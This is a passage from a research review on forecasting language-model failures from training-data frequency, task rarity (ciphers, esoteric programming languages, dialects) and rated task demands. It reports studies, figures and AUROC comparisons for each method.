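The average log-probability of the answer, a measure of how much probability the model gave each token as it produced it, was a better predictor than counts in every test. Adding counts to it improved prediction only a little. On trivia questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.1%. On a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from about 64% to 73%, but results varied so much between runs that the true size of the gain is unclear.

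An AUROC of 0.6 is too low for most uses, since abstention was already costly at 0.71 in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues counted strings of words, but counting entities or verified answers might predict failure better. The *NanoKnow* results allow a rough comparison. The 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 19.6% of search queries when the corpus contained a verified answer, and 0.8% when the search found none. About two thirds of the queries had a verified answer. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.68 for a predictor that only checks whether the search found a verified answer.

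But using this predictor requires knowing the answer. So does using Kandpal and colleagues' count for the Dante question, because someone has to look up "Florence". A forecaster who doesn't know where Dante was born can count only mentions of Dante, and that count works worst for rare pairs, where a forecast matters most. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, counts of the question's entity alone did not correlate with accuracy. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) also found that the count for the pair tracked accuracy more closely than either entity's popularity did.

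An assistant could let the model answer first and then count how often the proposed pair appears in the training data. The forecast then becomes a check on a finished answer, and that check is unreliable. According to *Popular but Wrong*, a model may choose an entity simply because it is popular. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that answers with very high counts were often wrong.

One kind of error becomes more common as subjects become more popular. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped questions by how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page. From the least to the most popular group, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy rose from 5% to 52%. Errors in which the model followed a strong but misleading association with the subject also rose, from 1% of answers to 14%. They made up almost 30% of errors in the most popular group, where a forecast based on popularity would have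 predicted the fewest errors.

### Which name to count

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions while changing only the subject's name, using alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about him under his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also identified a footballer's sport correctly when given his nickname, Pepillo II, but not his full name, José García Castro. Missing accents and other small spelling changes seldom affected the answer, while aliases and abbreviations did so more often.

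For the ten models with public training data, the researchers counted how often an entity appeared under any name and how often it appeared under the name used in the question. They then computed each count's partial correlation with accuracy, which measures what one count adds once the other is known. Across all questions, the partial correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.15 for the entity count and from 0.04 to 0.10 for the name count. When a question used the title of the entity's Wikipedia article, the name count added almost nothing to the entity count. It therefore makes sense to count the entity under all its names first, and to be more careful when a question uses an unusual name.

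None of the partial correlations reached 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation. Yet when Nishida and colleagues sorted Pythia-12B's questions into 20 groups by frequency, average accuracy rose with frequency, as usual. Averaging over a group of about 200 questions hides nearly all the differences between them, but a forecast for one question has to capture those differences.

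Most questions also lacked usable counts. Only 4,284 of 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name had them in Pythia's corpus. Nishida and colleagues left out the rest because a count of zero can mean either that the corpus lacks the name or that the linker failed to recognize it. Kandpal and colleagues dropped zero counts for a similar reason. The published curves are therefore least informative about the rarest questions.

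Even if something never appears in the training data, a model might either invent an answer about it or decline to give one. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 kinds of relation, using made-up entities that no training data could cover. The models invented answers more often for relations where a single linear transformation of the model's internal representation of a subject comes closer to its representation of the correct object. The correlation between this closeness and the rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. The kind of relation a question asks about can therefore help predict whether a model will invent an answer about something absent from the training data.

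### When the right answer is the less familiar one

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the frequency of entities in the training data affects how a model answers easy questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" In the pretraining corpus of the open model family OLMo 2, France is mentioned 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. A model that picks the country mentioned more often will choose France, although Brazil is about 15 times as large.

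They trained small models on web text with some synthetic comparisons mixed in, and saved copies throughout training. For each copy, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's choice from the log ratio of the two mention counts, the log ratio of the true areas, and a constant for any habit of picking the first or last name. For France against Brazil, the frequency term is ln(211.5/67.3) = 1.15, which favours France, and the area term is ln(0.552/8.51) = −2.74, which favours Brazil. They removed each term in turn and measured how much worse the regression became, to see which term mattered at that point in training.

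The models chose by frequency very early in training, later by position, and then by area. How far they progressed depended on the share of synthetic comparisons in the data. With 0.01% or none, they never moved beyond position, while with 1% they went straight from frequency to the correct method.

Chan and colleagues also changed the training text so that all countries occurred about equally often. The early preference for familiar names became much weaker, and the models learned the correct method sooner. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the shortcut, although selecting text to even them out also changes the topics it covers.

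The OLMo 2 models, which trained only on natural text, went through the same phases in the same order on the country question. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions never stopped choosing by position. The 13-billion version learned to compare areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion.

Counting how often each country appears in the training data would miss these failures, since neither country is rare. Comparing the two counts is more informative. Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the correct country was also the more familiar one, so an assistant has some reason to distrust an answer that names the much better-known of two options. Counts can't predict the errors of a model that chooses by position, but asking the question again with the countries swapped would reveal that habit.

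### Where counting breaks down

Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to count how often something appears in a proxy corpus. A proxy may work reasonably well, since Kandpal and colleagues found that five public corpora ranked questions by number of relevant documents in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), and the retrieval system QuCo-RAG relies on such counts. But a proxy can be newer than the model and contain reports of events that were not in its training data. It also lacks any text that the developer bought or generated. Even a few synthetic sentences can matter, as they did in Renduchintala and Bhatia's grammar experiment.

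Translation causes a similar gap. BLOOM's training data covers many languages, but Kandpal and colleagues counted only the English documents. A fact that appears a thousand times in the French documents could still have a count near zero.

Counts of relevant documents can be too low or too high. They may omit a document that refers to Dante only as "the author of the *Divine Comedy*", and they may include one that mentions Dante and Florence without stating where he was born. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that their method had labelled relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something related.

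Post-training changes what a low count predicts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, describes how post-training can teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. A low count might then predict a refusal instead of a wrong answer. Nishida and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing OLMo 2 before its later training stages, so their counts covered the text the models were trained on. Users of a finished product can't test the model at that earlier stage.

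A frequency count may fail to predict a model's errors if it counts the wrong thing. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models, including GPT-5.2, assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models hallucinated its code was only −0.04. However, the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not the models' training data. A condition that doctors mention every day may seldom appear on the web next to its numerical code, and a model would have to learn that pairing to assign the code correctly.

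A model can get a fact right without having seen it in training if it can work the fact out. Kalai and Vempala excluded such facts from their theory, along with anything that follows from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later version of the theory, distinguishes one-off details, where errors are unavoidable, from recurring regularities such as grammar, where errors can be avoided. A model can still fail on regularities, as the grammar experiments showed, but the share of facts seen once in training can't be used to estimate how often it will.

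Many failures on easy tasks can't be predicted from how often something appears in the training data. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, frequency in that data could not have predicted that one would fail and the other succeed. They suspect that models struggle with this task because they read the word as a few multi-letter tokens, such as "EEP", rather than as separate letters.

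Other easy tasks have no obvious entity to count. A question about which mugs are steaming contains only common words, just as the nearly solved boards in Bhatia's puzzle experiment contained only common tiles. For such tasks, a forecaster could instead rate how unusual the whole task is.

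## Familiar tasks in unfamiliar forms: ciphers, obscure programming languages and dialects

A person who can undo a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet can also undo one that moves each letter 12 places, but the 13-place cipher is over 100 times as common in web text. If such differences in frequency affect a model's accuracy, a forecaster could count how often each form of a task appears in web text, instead of how often each fact appears.

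### Why probability could matter when it shouldn't

Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of Internet text. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) expected this training to affect performance even on tasks that have a single correct answer. They expected a model to do better when the task is common (task probability), when the correct answer is a likely piece of text (output probability) and, in fewer cases, when the input is a likely piece of text (input probability).

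Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In decoding, the input is the coded message, and P(input | output) is the chance that a given sentence turns into that message when someone encodes it. This chance is 1 for the right sentence and 0 for every other, so it shouldn't matter how likely a sentence is as English. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that exact.

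In one test, the correct answer mentioned names that "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 wrote "changed", which differs by one letter. To use invented numbers, suppose a model assigns a P(input | output) of 0.9 to the sentence with "chanted" and 0.02 to the one with "changed", but rates the sentence with "changed" as 100 times as likely in English. The two products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong sentence comes out more than twice as probable. If the model had decoded the cipher perfectly, the 0.02 would have been 0, which would have ruled out the wrong sentence.

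Such errors are more likely on rare tasks, because a model that has seen few examples of a task has noisier estimates of P(input | output). Unusual inputs make them more likely only when the model needs to have seen that exact input in training, as with questions about public figures' birthdays. Input probability had a large effect on birthday questions for all five models that McCoy and colleagues tested, but little or no effect on most other tasks.

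### One message, two shifts

To decode a message with a shift of 13, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract 13 from each and add 26 to any result below 1. A shift of 12 takes the same steps:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded with a shift of 13 | F (6) | G (7) | N (14) | L (12) |
| Subtract 13, add 26 if below 1 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Coded with a shift of 12 | E (5) | F (6) | M (13) | K (11) |
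| Subtract 12, add 26 if below 1 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Message | S | T | A | Y |

GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts in the web corpus C4. People use 1 to explain the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and puzzle forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded fewer than 3% of the messages with each of the other 22 shifts.

Arithmetic doesn't explain this pattern. Small shifts take less counting, but GPT-4 failed at a shift of 2. A shift of 13 is convenient because moving forward or back gives the same letter, but shifts of 1 and 3 lack this property. The models also passed a spelling test, so they had some access to the letters inside their tokens.

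How common a shift is was a good predictor of whether GPT-4 would fail on it. If users asked about all 25 shifts equally often, a forecaster who marked the three common ones as safe and the rest as risky would reach an AUROC of at least 0.81. The counts of facts in the previous section reached only about 0.6 to 0.7.

The probability of the correct output also affected accuracy. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Like a count for a pair of entities, this probability is hard to use to predict failures without knowing the answer, and a wrong answer may look more natural than the right one. For example, when given a message about a professor encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 returned the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

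McCoy and colleagues found that models also did better on common forms of other tasks. Models were better at making a word from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters, and better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 was better at computing (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31. Even tiny variations in a task could affect accuracy. Pig Latin turns "frog" into "ogfray", but players disagree about what to add to words that begin with a vowel. The models tended to be more accurate with the versions that a large public corpus mentioned more often, even though the counts ranged only from 0 for "-say" to 68 for "-way".

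### What changed with reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have closed most of these gaps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The preview scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they compared.

The researchers made two of the tests harder because the originals might have become too easy to show a difference. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at decoding messages with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the decoded message was unlikely. Across the cipher messages, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

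On the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, o1 also used far more tokens, even though its accuracy hardly changed. It got 100% of first-letter acronyms right and 99.9% of second-letter ones. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions. Long reasoning can therefore be a sign that a task is unusual for a model, but it doesn't by itself predict failure, since the extra reasoning worked in these cases.

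Later tests support this. In *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) gave models 25 seven-letter words at each of the 25 shifts. With a plain instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of them. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4%. It missed only ten of the 625 words, so knowing the shift can't help a forecaster much. But all the words were likely ones, so the test doesn't cover unlikely answers, which gave o1 the most trouble.

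o3-mini's score fell from 98.4% to 24.6% when a different prompt told it to choose a strategy first. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format, and counting the ciphers in the training data would not have predicted it.

Whether the model writes out the steps may matter more than the shift does. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o with 25 texts in real words and 25 in nonsense words, and asked it both to decode and to encode:

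| | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding real words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

GPT-4o listed every letter and its replacement when it decoded, but gave only the answer when it encoded. Musawi and Lu also asked it for a complete table of letter replacements followed by the answer. GPT-4o's tables were correct, but it couldn't apply them reliably. On real words, it still got only 10% of the answers right at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9.

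None of these tests includes a model released in 2026. An assistant that can run code also doesn't need to shift letters one by one, because a few lines of Python can decode any shift cipher. McCoy and colleagues observed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks.

### Short programs in obscure languages

Code also allows a more demanding test of unusual forms, because the programming language itself can be rare. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a benchmark published in March and revised in May, uses five esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as puzzles or jokes. All five are Turing-complete, meaning they can perform any calculation that Python can.

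The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of 20, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program passes only if its output is exactly right on all six tests. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, received the language's documentation in the prompt. The best of them solved all 80 problems in Python.

| Language | What a program looks like | GitHub repositories | Best score |
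|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a tape of numbers | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid that the computer reads in several directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Nested functions built from s, k and i | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | A play whose dialogue does the calculation | 11 | 2.5% |

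Python therefore has between about 340 and over 60,000 times as many repositories as the esoteric languages. (These are repositories that their owners tagged with the language's name, so the true numbers are higher.)

In the esoteric languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest level. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and allowing eight attempts per problem helped little more. GPT-5.4 got the top score, 11.2%, when it had up to five rounds to revise its Befunge-98 programs using feedback from the interpreter (the program that runs the code). It solved 9 of the 20 easiest problems.

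The repository counts perfectly separate Python from the five esoteric languages, but they barely help to rank those five by best score, with a rank correlation of 0.1.

Sharma and Chopra also sorted GPT-5.4's failures by type. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% of failures were syntax errors, which make a program invalid, while 35–60% were logic errors, where the program runs but gives the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70–100% of attempts failed before the program could start. Sharma and Chopra's interpretation is that a model with some exposure to a language learns to write valid code but mistranslates the algorithm, while a model with less exposure doesn't learn to write valid code.

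Their own counts fit this account only loosely, since Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98 but the models made far more syntax errors in it. A more direct explanation for those errors is that the models kept adding visible characters, such as an introduction in English, and the interpreter rejected every program that contained one.

### Rare, or just hard?

Esoteric languages are deliberately awkward to use, so the low scores might have little to do with rarity. Brainfuck, for instance, has no command that prints a number, so a program that adds two integers has to read and write them digit by digit while keeping track of where each value is stored on the tape.

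Sharma and Chopra agree that the syntax is exotic by design, and even call this more important than the lack of training data. In an appendix, though, they argue that difficulty alone can't explain such a collapse. AI systems have done well at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open problems, so hard tasks don't generally reduce their scores to single digits. Models also remain accurate in Rust and other languages that are less common than Python. And on another benchmark, scores fell gradually as problems about convex functions became more deeply nested, instead of dropping straight to zero.

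The mathematical successes are weak evidence, because finding a proof and keeping track of thousands of tape movements are hard in different ways. Rust is a better comparison, but it is more common than Brainfuck and also much less awkward, since its designers meant people to use it. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a causal claim would need an experiment with an invented language that varies only the amount of training and keeps the syntax equally complex. Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiments with grammar came closer, because they changed what the model saw in training.

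It's also doubtful whether these tasks are easy for people. One of the researchers solved most of the problems using the same documentation, but could also run the interpreter. The models could do that only in some versions of the test, and for at most five rounds.

### The same problems with a workspace

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested models under better working conditions. It used the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each model worked as an agent in its own folder, where it could write files, run programs without limit and reuse earlier work on later problems. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and was told how many of the six hidden tests each had passed.

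Two models took part in both studies. The ranges for EsoLang-Bench cover its five ways of prompting:

| Language | GPT-5.4, EsoLang-Bench | GPT-5.4, workspace | Kimi K2.5, EsoLang-Bench | Kimi K2.5, workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5–6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5–11.2% | 100% | 0–2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 1.2–2.5% | 100% | 0–1.2% | 2.5% |

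With a workspace, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. Their results on familiar work would not have suggested such a gap. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real problems from Python projects, GPT-5.4 scores 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scores 76.8%. (The study's settings list Kimi's identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier model, so its workspace results may not belong to K2.5.)

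The rules for Whitespace may also have differed. The later study told agents that visible characters are ignored, but in EsoLang-Bench they made a program fail. This could explain part of the rise from 0% to 100%, though probably not much of it, because the spaces in a stray English sentence would still act as commands.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves, a technique called metaprogramming. This in effect turned a rare task into a common one. To add two integers in Brainfuck, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator in Python, where it could name positions on the tape and reuse code. The resulting Brainfuck program was 24,500 characters long and passed every test.

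To find out how much this mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned generators and made the two best agents write the esoteric languages directly. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 to 29. The generators didn't have to be in Python. Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript generators and 55 with Rust generators, and GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

The researchers enforced the ban on generators by removing the agents' access to the command line, so some of the drop could come from losing its other uses, such as scripts for testing. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems under the ban, compared with between 2 and 5 in EsoLang-Bench, so something else in the new set-up must have helped as well. The most likely explanation is that the agents could test their programs repeatedly.

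Sharma and colleagues note in their summary of the study that Befunge-98 scores also fell sharply under the ban, while Whitespace and Shakespeare scores barely changed. These results help separate the effect of a language's rarity from that of its difficulty. Brainfuck scores fell sharply even though it has the most repositories of the four, and Shakespeare scores barely changed even though it has the fewest, so scarcity can't explain the difference. The length and fragility of the programs can, since one misplaced symbol in a long Brainfuck program may break everything after it. GPT-5.4 could evidently write in a language with 11 tagged repositories, provided it had the documentation and a way to test its work.

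Better tools help some models much more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 4 Brainfuck problems with a workspace, 3 when it also received written advice to use generators, and 7 with a library of ready-made helper code. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 with or without the advice, but 64 with the library. Allowing more interpreter runs also helped Opus on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 but left Haiku near the bottom.

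A forecast based on rarity therefore has to specify the model and its tools. A forecaster who learns from EsoLang-Bench that GPT-5.4 fails 97.5% of Brainfuck problems might forecast a 0.975 probability of failure on each problem when the model has a workspace. With the workspace, the model fails only one problem in 80, so the forecaster's Brier score would be 0.94, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

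The same applies to a company's private configuration language, which may be just as rare in public text. An agent that can run the company's software may be much more likely to get a request right than a chatbot that has only read the manual.

### The same question in another dialect

Few people need a Brainfuck program, but many write in a dialect that is less common in training text than standard English. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) introduced ReDial, a set of 1,216 parallel prompts in standard English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The prompts cover four kinds of reasoning problem, and human writers produced the AAVE versions. The models tested did worse on the AAVE versions, even when told to reason step by step.

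Scores also fell when software added typical AAVE grammar to the standard prompts, but by less than they did with the human versions. The researchers attribute the difference to conversational norms that the software's rules miss. A forecaster who counted only unusual spellings and verb forms would therefore underestimate the drop.

The gap persists in newer models. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran a modified ReDial on GPT-5.5 and its smaller version, and on open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Every family did worse in AAVE at every size tested.

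One possible cause is that dialect spellings break into more tokens. "Building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" becomes three. Yang tested this by making nine open models read standard and dialect text one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so how the text is split when the model is used can't be the main cause. The models were still trained on ordinary tokens, though, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from how text was split during training.

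Yang also compared how the two versions of each problem would change a model in training. For each text, she computed the gradient, the direction in which training on it would adjust the model's weights. The gradients for two versions of the same problem differed more than those for two unrelated texts in standard English, although they should be similar if a model learns mainly from a problem's content. This suggests that practice on a problem in standard English carries over poorly to the same problem in AAVE. But the gradient reflects every token in a text, including small choices of wording, so some of the difference would arise even if the model had learned the underlying reasoning equally well.

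It's easy to detect that a dialect is unfamiliar to a model. In 93% of pairs, the nine models were more uncertain about the next token while reading the AAVE version. But this uncertainty only helps predict failures for the dialect as a whole, not for individual requests. An assistant that used it to decide when to warn users would attach warnings to nearly everything some people wrote, including the many requests it could handle well.

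Low-resource languages, which have little digital text, are harder to study in this way because the facts people ask about often change along with the language. Badhe and colleagues review research that found severe drops in performance in African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi, where scarce data and complex word forms compound each other. They also describe a case where only the form changes. Many people type Indian languages in Latin letters, and models handle these messages less well than the same messages in the native script, even when the models seem to have understood what the user wants. The amount of text in each language wouldn't predict this gap, since both messages are in the same language.

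## Forecasting failure from a description of the task

A question about steaming mugs contains no rare words, but we can still describe what it demands, such as looking closely and counting. An assessor is a model that uses descriptions like this to forecast whether another model will answer correctly. To build one, researchers give a language model thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the assessor to predict the marks from the questions. The assessor can then forecast whether the language model will get a new question right before the language model answers it.

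Many assessors work directly from a question's text, so they can rely on shortcuts. If a model failed most of the chemistry questions in the training set, its assessor may treat the word "molecule" as a sign of failure, which won't help with a new kind of task. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each question by the abilities and knowledge it demands, in a collection of rated questions called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). A supplement to the paper cites a study by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's results only slightly better than chance, so an assessor can be useful without being very accurate.

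### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rating scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as understanding text, reasoning logically and judging what one does and doesn't know. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The other two measure volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer, and atypicality, which is how unusual the question is.

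Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, the share of people who can answer a question falls tenfold with each level above 1, so nearly everyone can answer at level 1, about one person in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. Zhou and colleagues leave checking these proportions to future work, and one of their own examples doesn't fit them. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. They suggest a rating of 4 for understanding other minds, but most adults and many five-year-olds give the right answer, so a high rating doesn't always mean that people find a task hard.

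A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options and 100 for a good open question.

GPT-4o rated every question, using written instructions that gave three example questions for each level. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions on each scale and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

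The questions came from 20 benchmarks published in 2024, with 63 tasks in total. The researchers started with 21,996 questions and removed those that GPT-4o marked as especially ambiguous, subjective or likely to have a wrong answer key. They also removed questions on which two AI graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer. Performance on the remaining 16,108 is probably easier to predict than performance on the requests an assistant receives, many of which are ambiguous.

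### Abilities on the same scales

Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to measure a model's abilities on the same scales. For each scale, they take the questions that rate no higher on any other scale, plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike accuracy, ability on this definition should not depend on which questions a benchmark's authors picked.

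Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands can explain results that look inconsistent. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming abstractions. It correctly answered 90.5% of questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically rate 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. On the hard part of OlymMATH, where the ratings are around 4 and sometimes 5, it correctly answered 13.3%. It did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of science questions, than on the easier part of OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%) because GPQA requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, although it requires less reasoning than OlymMATH.

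Some capability may therefore look uneven because the user is judging difficulty on the wrong scale. A user who sees that a question needs little reasoning may overlook how much knowledge it needs. But the fitted curves always slope downwards, so they can't represent a model that fails an easy version of a task and solves a harder one, such as Bhatia's 15-puzzle model, which solved an 88-move board and failed a one-move board.

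The abilities also give a forecast that doesn't require training an assessor. For an ability a and a demand d, the estimated chance of meeting the demand is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

An ability of 4.5 gives a 92% chance of meeting a demand of 2 and a 38% chance of meeting a demand of 5. The supplement combines the 18 values of s, plus the chance of a lucky guess, into one forecast:

S = [(s₁^r + … + s₁₉^r) / 19]^(1/r)

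With r = 1, this is an ordinary average. Smaller values of r give more weight to the demands that the model is least likely to meet. This makes sense because reading well can't make up for not knowing the chemistry. For two values of 0.9 and 0.1, an ordinary average gives 0.5, while r = 0.25 gives 0.35. Of the three settings in the supplement, r = 0.25 ranked questions best, with an average AUROC of 0.76, but its calibration was poor, with an expected calibration error of about 0.11.

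### From ratings to forecasts

For better forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, on the 19 numbers. Each tree uses yes-or-no tests, such as whether logical reasoning is rated above 3, to sort questions into small groups of similar questions. The forecast for a new question is the AI model's average success rate in the groups where the question ends up.

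They trained a separate forest for each of 15 models, the best of which was OpenAI's o1. They also trained two kinds of assessor on the text of the questions. One was a random forest that received the average of each question's word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The other was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which read the whole question. Training the Llama assessor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each subject model, compared with 4 seconds on a laptop for the forest that used the ratings.

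Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) first reported the results in a preprint with the same title, and the *Nature* version gives the same averages. The ratings gave an average AUROC of 0.84 when the test questions came from tasks that were also in the training set, 0.81 when whole tasks were held out of training, and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were held out. The fine-tuned Llama matched the ratings on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on held-out tasks, while the word embeddings scored 0.81 and 0.74. On held-out benchmarks, both text-based assessors lost much more accuracy than the ratings did.

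The forecasts from the ratings were also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on held-out benchmarks. (All these averages give more weight to models that answered more questions correctly. An unweighted average for familiar tasks would be about 0.83.)

These scores are clearly better than the 0.6 to 0.7 achieved by counts of facts, but the tests aren't directly comparable. Part of the advantage comes from mixing very different benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 98.9% of questions correctly on a benchmark about dates and 27.2% on one about chemistry. With equal numbers of questions from each, a predictor that only checked which benchmark a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.88. A high score on such a mixture therefore doesn't show that an assessor can tell which date questions the model will fail.

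Those are the failures that matter most for easy tasks. For o1, the forest put 8,926 of the 16,108 questions in its safest group, where it forecast a success rate above 90%. If o1 failed 5% of these, it would have about 450 failures there, nearly a fifth of its total. The forecasts would be well calibrated but give no useful warning of any of these failures.

A much simpler method also comes fairly close on new material. In a test reported in the supplement, GPT-4o only rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. A forest trained on this single rating had an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both held-out tasks and held-out benchmarks. Using the 19 numbers instead of this rating improves AUROC by about 0.11 on familiar tasks but only about 0.05 on held-out benchmarks.

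### The atypicality rating

Atypicality is the closest ADeLe comes to a measure of rarity. It covers how uncommon the task is and how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. Zhou and colleagues included it mainly because of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test question in training and may remember the answer.

GPT-4o bases this rating on the question and the written instructions, not on corpus counts. The people who checked its ratings had no counts either, so their agreement shows only that the ratings match human impressions of what is unusual. McCoy and colleagues' ciphers would make a good test. Shifts of 12 and 13 require the same reasoning, but GPT-4 could decode only the shift of 13, which is more common. The atypicality rating could predict this failure only if it was higher for a shift of 12.

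In an appendix to the preprint, which became part of the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues compare forests trained on different sets of ratings. This table gives the average AUROC of each:

| Ratings available to the forest | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
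| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The six most important, which exclude atypicality | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

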